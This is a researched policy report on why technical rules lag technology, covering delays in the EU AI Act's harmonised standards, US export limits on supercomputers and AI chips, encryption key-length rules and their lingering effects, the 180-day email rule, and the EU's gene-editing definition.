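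CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write standards for the AI Act, follow much the same process. For a harmonised standard, the European Commission also starts the work with a formal request and checks the finished standard against the law before citing it in the Official Journal.

ISO sets a target timeline for each project. ISO/IEC/ITU's *New work items* (2026) lists some proposals on an 18-month track and others on a 36-month track, and ISO usually estimates that a standard takes about three years. The twelve-week enquiry and eight-week final vote together take less than five months. The rest of the time goes mostly to drafting and settling comments, and nobody can know in advance how long a group of experts will need to agree.

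Revisions can be slow too. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, published their standard on AI concepts and terminology in 2022. Their members did not approve an amendment to cover generative AI until late 2025, about three years after ChatGPT's release, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce.

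### What slows internet standards

The best statistics come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet and keeps public archives of its drafts. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied 2,601 drafts that IETF committees received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Those that became standards took an average of 774 days (2.1 years) from first submission to final revision. The time rose by 49 days a year over the period.

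During those years the internet turned from an academic network into a business, and Simcoe wanted to know whether this had caused the slowdown. This is hard to test because commercially valuable standards may also be technically harder. But the IETF also publishes documents that it doesn't endorse, such as experiments and advice on implementation. These pass through the same review, often in the same committee, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If a committee is slow because its subject is hard or its chair is disorganised, both kinds of document should be delayed. Extra delay that affects only the standards suggests that companies are fighting over whose technology is adopted.

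Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of email addresses on a committee's mailing list that belonged to private companies. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the unendorsed documents. The private share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight more months for a typical standard. The effect was larger where the technology was changing faster, which is discouraging for efforts to standardise AI quickly.

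The comparison is imperfect because authors can move a contested proposal onto the unendorsed track. Simcoe partly corrected for this by using the wording of each first draft to infer which track its authors originally intended.

Simcoe also has a theory of why commercial stakes cause delay. In the model, committee members bring new proposals in each round, and the committee accepts the first one whose quality reaches a threshold, *q\**. If *p* is the chance that a round produces a good enough proposal, the expected number of rounds is 1/*p*. Some waiting is worthwhile because a better proposal may turn up. But when the winner gains more than everyone else and can't cheaply compensate the losers, the losers hold out and *q\** rises too high. If that cuts *p* from one in four to one in eight, the expected wait rises from four rounds to eight.

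The slowdown continued after the period Simcoe's data cover. McQuistin and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from about 15 months in 2001 to more than three years in 2020. New documents also increasingly amend or replace earlier ones, so they have to stay compatible with more existing technology. This is a plausible cause of delay, although the two trends could have risen together for other reasons.

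### The AI Act's standards

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards, all for high-risk systems. These areas include risk management, dataset quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
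| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| 22 January 2026 | The first public enquiry closes |
| June–July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve and publish the first standard |
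| 14 October 2026 | The first standard takes legal effect |

The original deadline allowed 23 months for all ten areas, less than the IETF took on average to produce a single standard in Simcoe's data. For the first 14 of those months, the committee worked from a law whose text wasn't final.

In *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation to national governments, the committee said the work was delayed because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. The Commission mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community has seen. Smith also notes that the law calls for standards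 in areas where no state of the art exists.

In 2023, ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI, but its goals and definitions didn't match those of the AI Act, so the Commission asked for a new one. The new drafts depend on each other, and ETUC reported in December 2025 that the committee expected gaps and overlaps between its working groups' texts. The committee was also reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk-management draft, and rewriting the cybersecurity draft after the Commission found that it couldn't serve as a harmonised standard.

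By then CEN and CENELEC had decided to depart from their usual procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main measures. A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a final vote and leave the comments for the next version. According to ETUC, they also postponed new projects that the Commission hadn't requested.

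Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported that specialists on the committee strongly opposed the decision and that critics thought it broke the standards bodies' own rules. The law firm CMS summarised the complaint as a loss of consensus, though the public enquiry remained.

EN 18286, the first standard to be finished, took 41 months to take legal effect, and drafting took about 70 per cent of that time. The standard describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a company controls how it designs, documents and monitors its AI systems. About 29 months passed between the Commission's request and the start of the enquiry. The enquiry and the work on comments took another seven, ending with formal approval, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates to 11 June 2026. The standard took legal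 effect four months later, on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Skipping an eight-week vote can't save much of the total, so the small drafting group was probably the more important of the two measures.

EN 18286 covers only quality management, one of the ten areas. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that the standards for risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets were all still drafts in July 2026. A quality management system consists largely of procedures, and companies have long used similar systems for other products. Standards that must specify how to measure bias or robustness are harder to agree on and will probably become outdated sooner as the technology changes.

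### How a fixed date came to depend on an open-ended process

The AI Act originally scheduled most duties for high-risk systems to begin on 2 August 2026. The first request set the deadline for the standards 16 months earlier, which would have given companies time to adapt. The second request moved the deadline to August 2026, which removed that interval.

The duties didn't legally depend on the standards, and a company may show in its own way that it complies with the Act. But if it follows a harmonised standard, public authorities have to prove that it doesn't comply. Without a standard, a company has to guess what evidence an inspector will accept. More than 110 EU businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because standards and guidance were missing, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

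On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with fixed dates as an outer limit. Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept fixed dates:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

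The law firm Steptoe reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have started. Parliament and the Council, facing a deadline they had set themselves, had signed it less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, well under half the average time for an EU law.

Late standards were one of several causes. The recitals to the amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also cite delays in setting up national authorities, in publishing guidance, and in producing the "common specifications" that the AI Act lets the Commission write itself if standards are missing.

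The postponement also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company that puts a hiring system on sale in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The delay therefore gives companies sixteen more months to release products that may never have to comply. Some of these products will lose the exemption, since companies that keep improving their AI systems will eventually make a significant change.

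The same problem could recur in 2027. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its legal effect. At that pace, any other standard would have to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 to take effect before 2 December 2027, and even then companies would have no time to adapt. The committee had planned to open several enquiries in early 2026, so some drafts may be further along. The Commission is preparing interim guidelines in case the standards are late again, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

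A floating date would have spared companies from duties they didn't know how to meet. It would also have given the companies on the committee a reason to work slowly, since every month of disagreement would have postponed their obligations, up to the outer limit. Fixed dates avoid that incentive, but they need a fallback that officials finish well before the deadline.

### What slow agreement buys

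Economists have argued that slow committees can be worth the wait. Simcoe writes that Farrell and Saloner's 1988 theory predicts that committees are slower than markets but more likely to get everyone to adopt the same technology. A market can settle on a standard quickly, or it can split between rival products that don't work together.

The evidence that formal agreement leads to wider use is mostly indirect. Rysman and Simcoe found in 2008 that patents related to standards received more citations after their owners disclosed them to a standards body, which suggests that endorsement draws attention to a technology. But citations measure other inventors' interest rather than use in products, and owners may disclose patents just as a technology is already taking off. The finding also doesn't show that standards agreed slowly do better than those agreed quickly.

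The argument may also apply only partly to AI. A compatibility standard such as an internet protocol needs little enforcement, because a device that doesn't follow it can't communicate with the others. A company gains no such benefit from measuring bias the same way its competitors do. It will follow the AI Act's standards mainly for legal protection or because customers ask for them. Broad agreement may still make a standard more workable, since the people who must apply it can point out mistakes before it takes effect.

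### A code of practice in nine months

The EU took a faster route for general-purpose models. The AI Act called for a code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties. Work began on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months later. The code was ten weeks late but came out three weeks before the duties began.

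Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the text. Nearly a thousand participants could comment on drafts, but they didn't have to reach consensus, and national standards bodies had no vote. This removed the stage that caused most of the delay to the high-risk standards. The task was also narrower. Only a small number of companies build the most capable models, while the high-risk standards have to suit everything from recruitment software to medical devices.

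The code carries less legal weight than harmonised standards. A developer can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the European Commission notes that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a binding implementing act, on the grounds that their legal effect is limited. Because nobody had to agree to the final text, companies could decline to sign it, as Meta did in July 2025, although Meta still has to meet the underlying duties.

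Under the AI Act, the code is a temporary solution that developers may rely on until a harmonised standard is available. The EU had no comparable document ready for high-risk systems in August 2026, so it postponed the duties for those systems when the standards were late.

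## Export limits on computers and AI chips, 1990s to 2026

The United States has required licences to export computers above a set level of performance since the 1980s, and AI chips since 2022. Officials can set a hardware limit fairly quickly because it is only a number or two, whereas standards committees struggled to agree on any text for the AI Act. It has been harder to keep the limit sensible as hardware improves and manufacturers respond to it.

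### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports of the ten or so fastest models, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a definition of a supercomputer as any machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more.

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. To find a computer's rating, an engineer takes the peak rate at which each part could carry out operations, adjusts for the length of the numbers it handles, and combines the results for all the processors. The rating depends only on the hardware, so a manufacturer can calculate it without running any software.

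In February 1994 the threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS. The Clinton administration had wanted 2,000, but Japan would not accept a limit that high. Two years later the administration sorted countries into four tiers. The third contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, where officials feared buyers might use the computers for military purposes. Military buyers there needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers for anything above 7,000. The civilian limit then rose 27-fold in six years, according to figures in McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, and two GAO reports.

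| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) | Months since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 42 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (now also for military buyers) | 7 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 4 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 |

Meanwhile, ordinary computers were catching up with the limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists two chips on sale in October 1999, from AMD and Motorola, that scored 2,130 and 2,469 MTOPS. A computer with just one of them exceeded the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS set in January 1996. That limit was therefore useful for at most three years and nine months, and probably less, because computers with several chips would have passed it sooner. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence under the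 1996 civilian limit.

### Six months' notice to Congress

Congress made the limits harder to update. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, passed in November 1997, required exporters to notify the government before they sold a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If one of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The president could raise the threshold, but the new one took effect only six months after he justified it in a report to Congress.

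The notification rule soon covered many harmless sales. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers for third-tier countries, and only 141 of them, or 3.4 per cent, needed a licence.

The six-month delay mattered because the administration left almost no margin when it raised a limit. In July 1999 it announced a new military limit of 6,500 MTOPS, which couldn't take effect until the end of January 2000. Manufacturers expected to sell a four-chip Intel machine rated at 6,250 MTOPS by July 2000, so the delay used up about half the time before common hardware nearly reached the new limit. The civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS took effect at once, but it was barely above the 12,251 expected of an eight-chip machine.

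The limit of 28,000 MTOPS, announced in August 2000, was just as tight. Officials expected eight-chip computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available early in 2001, which left a margin of 8 per cent. The fastest chip in GAO's list for October 1999 was rated at 2,469, and the industry expected one rated at 6,100 by autumn 2000. If performance kept growing at that rate, about 2.5-fold a year, that margin would last roughly a month. The Bureau of Export Administration didn't publish the formal rule, *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), until 13 October, six weeks after the announcement. That month Congress cut its own waiting period to 60 days.

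### A floor and a ceiling

The January 1996 increase drew on *Building on the Basics*, a study that the Departments of Commerce and Defense had commissioned. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) wanted a way to choose a limit that other people could check and repeat. They argued that export limits make sense only if some important military tasks need powerful computers, some worrying country can carry out those tasks, and governments can control who gets the machines.

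The last of these conditions sets the floor, which is the performance of the best computer that governments can't realistically control or the best that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. To judge whether governments could control a machine, the researchers looked at its size, the number sold, the number of dealers selling it, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. They put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

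To set the ceiling, they asked engineers and military users to name the least powerful computer that could do each job. A cluster of research and weapons-design tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a cluster of military operations, such as detailed battlefield weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. A limit above 7,000 would allow the export of computers capable of the first group of tasks. These minimum requirements tend to fall as better software does the same job with less computing. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS, a level of computing power that no workable limit could have withheld by 1995.

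Where to set the limit between the floor and the ceiling is a political choice. A cautious government sets it near the floor to control everything it can, while one that cares more about exports sets it just below the next important group of military uses. As a compromise, the researchers suggested looking for a level with many computer sales below it and many military uses above it.

Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. At the implied growth rate of about a third each year, the floor would have passed the 7,000 cluster around the start of 1997 and the 10,000 cluster in 1998. They therefore wanted the government to re-estimate both bounds at least every twelve months. They wrote that officials had tended to put off reviews until industry pressure became intense. An annual update looks feasible, since the whole study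 took about three months.

The government didn't follow this advice. It set the limit for civilian buyers at 7,000, at the edge of the first cluster, and left it there for three and a half years, about two and a half years longer than the study's forecast supported. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the study in 1998 in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and found that controls were still viable but much weaker. It was getting hard to name any use that was extremely important, within another country's reach and impossible on machines whose export couldn't be controlled.

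GAO doubted that the floor was as high as the 1995 study claimed. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) argued that the study lacked evidence that powerful computers were available worldwide or that governments didn't have the resources to control them, and criticised it for not assessing what countries of concern could do with the machines. GAO's 1999 report similarly criticised the president's justification for higher limits for not defining "widely available" and for implying more foreign competition than there was.

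These are fair criticisms of the evidence, and Goodman and colleagues conceded that they lacked time for a full survey of military uses. But their method at least shows what evidence would settle the question. The administration based its later increases almost entirely on the floor. It reported what industry was about to sell, and its August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of the 172 military uses that researchers had found on computers up to the new limit. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO was still asking for a more thorough analysis when the limit reached 190,000.

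### Clusters and the metric of 2006

Raising the limit more often would not have solved the problem of clusters, which are ordinary computers linked to work on one task. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the controls ineffective because people had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS from freely available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. An Indian computing centre on the US government's list of risky buyers was advertising such a cluster.

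MTOPS had also become a poor measure of single machines. The rating depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast the machine could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that the rating could differ from delivered performance by a factor of two, but it was not replaced until April 2006.

The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts trillions of 64-bit calculations per second and multiplies them by a weight:

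adjusted peak performance = Σ(weight × peak rate of each processor)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were common in specialised supercomputers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials wanted to lift controls on mass-market machines and keep them on specialised ones. At the new limit of 0.75, vector machines needed a licence above about 0.8 trillion calculations per second, and other machines needed one above 2.5 trillion.

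While rewriting the rules, the bureau found a figure of 500 MTOPS in the provisions on processing licence applications. Officials had repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main limits.

The limit still became outdated, even with a better unit of measurement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate their controls on computer exports, agreed in 2015 to raise the limit, and the US president sent Congress the required report in June 2016.

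### Chips made to fit the rules

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department limited the AI chips that companies could sell to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and if its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it used, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, met both thresholds, at 600 and 4,992.

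A month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as an A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It slowed the newer H100 in the same way in early 2023 and called the result the H800. The work on the A800 took slightly longer than a month, since officials had told Nvidia in late August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences. Still, slowing a chip's connections is much easier than designing a new chip.

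The department closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the condition on data exchange. It kept 4,800 as the main limit and added a measure of performance density, the chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without the second measure, a company could have sold several small chips, each below the limit, for customers to combine. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 now needed a licence if it scored at least 1,600. A lower band covered less powerful data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if they were fairly dense.

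Reports of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, appeared within about three weeks. It scores 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would have put it in the lower band. But the rules didn't limit memory speed, and the H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100. This matters for inference (running a trained model), which depends heavily on memory. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, which argued for blocking the chip, says it is 20 per cent faster at inference than the banned H100. Inference speed now also affects training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers.

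The government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped sales for a time. Another gap stayed open much longer. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* pointed out in May 2023 that the 2022 limits covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese company could legally use banned chips in someone else's data centre. The Commerce Department published a rule on this in November 2026.

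| Rule | Way round it | Time until the way round was public | Correction | Time from rule to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 limits | A800, with slower connections | 1 month | October 2023 | 12 months |
| October 2023 limits | H20, with fast memory | 3 weeks | April 2025 | 18 months |
| October 2022 limits | Renting chips abroad | none (always legal) | November 2026 | 49 months |

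The times for the chips run until each chip was first announced or reported, and deliveries came later. Even so, Nvidia found a way around each rule within weeks, while the government took a year or more to respond.

Companies kept using chips they had bought before their sale was banned. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, fourteen months after the United States banned the chip's sale.

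### Reversals and the rules in December 2026

The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would grant export licences. In May, two days before companies had to comply with a Biden-era rule capping chip exports to most of the world, the administration had announced that it would withdraw the rule.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, and the Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review the following month. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the department's measure, more than three times the 2023 limit. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), it is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy.

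Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China led to few sales at first. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible, and that both governments were watching closely. The head of the export-control bureau later pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

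The US tightened its policy again in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over links to a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips, which requires companies to get a licence before sending advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that the rule also covers arms-embargoed countries and five others. Reports of its start date conflict. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives 19 November, citing the bureau, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

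In early December, Nvidia could sell H200s to China if officials approved each licence, but not its newer Blackwell chips. Only executive policy kept Blackwell out, and Congress wanted to put the ban into law. By July, lawmakers had moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package.

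### Why the limits failed

The clearest failures of the MTOPS limits happened because the limits became outdated. Chipmakers improved the Athlon and the Pentium III for ordinary customers, not to get round an export rule, while the limits stayed the same. When performance grows this steadily, the formula for useful life works well, and a government can fix the problem by reviewing the limit often enough and leaving a larger margin.

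The AI chip limits are becoming outdated too. The 2023 rule covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that Huawei's Chinese-designed Ascend 910 chips probably fell within the controlled class. Under the method of Goodman and colleagues, that would already put the floor above 4,800. In that case, a limit on single chips can delay China only if Huawei can't make enough of its own.

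The A800 and H20 each appeared within weeks of a new rule, so the problem was the choice of metric, not its age. Engineers can learn from a published limit exactly which features they may keep, and they will keep the ones that customers value and the rule doesn't count. In 2022 that was raw speed, and in 2023 it was memory. MTOPS had the same weakness with clusters. The rental gap is similar, because the rule applied to who owned a chip, although what mattered was who used it. Updating the same number every year would have fixed none of these problems. Regulators need someone to work out in advance how a manufacturer would respond, and the power to add a new metric within weeks.

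The H200 decision was a change of policy. The 4,800 limit still separated the H200 from weaker chips when the president decided to allow its sale. Better forecasting can't prevent such reversals, and they make it harder to learn from the record, because when officials suspend a limit after a few months, no one can observe how long it would have lasted.

### What a temporary limit can buy

A limit can be worth having even if everyone expects it to fail. Goodman and colleagues argued that the United States gains when rivals face more cost, effort, delay and uncertainty in obtaining a technology. For example, officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were much harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A country could therefore get around the limit by building a cluster and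 still be worse off than if it had bought a supercomputer.

Estimates of the time gained are rough. If an H20 has a sixth of the power of an H200, and the performance a dollar buys rises by 49 per cent a year, the gap equals about four and a half years of progress. That is close to the most time the limit could gain, because a Chinese company could make up much of the difference by buying more H20s or renting better chips. For inference, where the H20 beat the H100, the 2023 limit may have gained no time.

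The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trail the leading closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's index. Some of that gap may be due to export limits on chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips, not money, were the company's main problem. But Chinese developers also rented chips, used stocks of H800 chips and trained on the outputs of American models, so the gap is a poor measure of what a well-enforced limit could achieve.

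The value of a delay also depends on what the government does with it. The fiscal year 2000 defence act required the Pentagon to report on countermeasures that might be needed against the military technology the United States was exporting. The report didn't have to cover computers that didn't need an export licence, including those that buyers could cluster. GAO recommended that the Pentagon study these computers, but the Pentagon declined.

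## Rules on encryption, email and gene technology that outlived their assumptions

By the late 1990s, the US bureau that limited computer exports also limited the strength of encryption in exported software. Faster hardware made the computer limits needlessly strict. It also made the encryption limits dangerous, because attackers could soon break the codes that companies could legally sell abroad.

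### Keys of 40 and 56 bits

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. An attacker who tries every possible key will eventually find the right one, so safety depends on how many possible keys there are. Each extra bit of key length doubles that count. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys.

For much of the 1990s, the only encryption products US companies could easily export were those with 40-bit keys. From 1997 they could also export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Officials argued that decrypting a single 56-bit message would take months on multimillion-dollar computer networks.

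In July 1998 EFF, a US digital-rights group, disproved this with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine, an ordinary PC connected to a large array of custom chips, attacked DES, a US government standard from 1977 that between a third and a half of encryption products used. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours by testing 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take nine and a half days, and trying every 40-bit key about 12 seconds.

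Five months later, on 31 December, the Commerce Department removed the key-recovery condition for exporting 56-bit products, but allowed longer keys only for certain customers, such as insurers, health organisations and online merchants (Federal Register, 1998). Less than three weeks after that, EFF (1999) and a worldwide team found another 56-bit key in under 23 hours. In January 2000, 18 months after the first demonstration, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export products with keys of any length to non-government customers. Other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement later agreed to drop their limits on key length, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002).

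A longer key would have been little burden to users. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, each extra bit keeps a message safe from this kind of search for another 18 months, and moving from 56 bits to 128 adds about a century. But the export rules were meant to deny foreign customers that margin. If an intelligence agency can break a key, a small company will be able to break one of the same length some years later, so no limit that served the policy could have kept messages safe for long.

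### Weak encryption that stayed installed

To comply with the rules, software makers had built a weaker "export-grade" mode into the programs that secure web connections. It used 512-bit keys of a different type, one that must be much longer to give the same protection. After the rules changed, many servers kept the mode so old programs could still connect.

On 3 March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker intercepted a browser's opening message and replaced it with a request for export-grade encryption. The server sent back a weak key, which many browsers accepted even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker then broke the key and could alter whatever passed between the browser and the server.

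The disclosure came less than two weeks before an election in New South Wales, Australia, that allowed online voting. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that a server connected to the voting site supported export-grade keys. The server changed its key about every hour, too often for the researchers to break it with the simple methods they had. They documented a weakness in a live election but did not document any tampering with votes.

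That same month, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, scanned 539,000 secure sites among the web's million most popular. They found that 8.4 per cent, or about 45,000, supported another export-grade mode, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing it. Their attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. The server signed its weak key, but the signed data didn't indicate which mode the key was for, so an attacker could pass it off as a normal one.

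These keys were easier to break because 92 per cent of the vulnerable sites used one of two prime numbers. After a week of preparation for each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds. In a talk, Bhargavan concluded that "obsolete crypto can bite you decades later".

Major browsers responded to Logjam by refusing short keys, which protected their users even when a site's owner did nothing. Some owners took no action for a long time, and *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) still found export-grade encryption on some of the sites that received its lowest grade.

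Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that 10 to 18 per cent of the sites in their samples still accepted versions of the web's security protocol that the internet's standards body had retired in 2021. New methods can spread much faster than old ones are dropped. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers became the default on 47 per cent of sites within 15 months of being standardised, and two large providers, Cloudflare and Fastly, accounted for nearly 70 per cent of this use. A provider can add a new method to thousands of sites at once, but it has little reason to switch off an old one that some customers may need.

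Repealing a technical requirement doesn't remove the required feature from products. Unused code can survive every upgrade, whereas chips eventually wear out or are no longer worth the electricity they use. A government that repeals such a requirement also needs someone to remove the feature. In 2015, browser makers did this more effectively than thousands of site owners could.

### Email older than 180 days

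In October 1986 the US Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which set out how investigators could obtain stored email. For messages up to 180 days old they needed a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. For older messages a subpoena was enough, and prosecutors can often issue one without a judge.

This made some sense when storage was expensive and email services usually kept a message only until the recipient downloaded it. Lawmakers saw a message left on a company's computer for six months as more like a business record than a private letter.

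Cheap storage meant that people no longer had to delete their email. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a free gigabyte for each user, hundreds of times what its main rivals offered. Years of private correspondence now sat on companies' servers, and the law gave most of it the weaker protection.

In *United States v. Warshak*, decided in December 2010, investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect their email to stay private, as they do with letters and phone calls, and that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed such searches. But the court let prosecutors use the emails because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith, so the outdated rule still affected Warshak in the case that overturned it.

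The ruling binds courts in only four states, but large email companies began to insist on warrants everywhere. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that the 180-day line had no principled basis. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require warrants for email of any age, and passed the bill again in 2017, but the Senate passed neither version. Agencies that bring civil cases, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, can't obtain criminal warrants and didn't want to lose access to email. In 2016 the bill's Senate sponsors withdrew it after colleagues tried to attach new surveillance powers.

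The 180-day threshold was still in the statute in 2025. It does less harm than it could, mainly because companies refuse to hand over old email without a warrant. Users therefore depend on company policy for a protection that the statute doesn't give them. Even when nearly everyone agrees that a rule is obsolete, it may stay in force if each attempt to repeal it reopens other disputes.

### Gene editing under a 2001 definition

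The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that doesn't occur naturally through mating or recombination. It exempts plants produced by mutagenesis, which breeders had used for decades, exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping any useful mutants. The directive therefore used the technique that produced a plant as a guide to how much scrutiny the plant needed.

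That became harder to defend after 2012, when Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. A breeder can use it to make one small change that could also have arisen by chance. It was unclear whether this counted as exempt mutagenesis until July 2018, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long record of safe use. Gene-edited plants therefore needed the full risk assessment and authorisation, while plants with many random mutations from radiation remained exempt.

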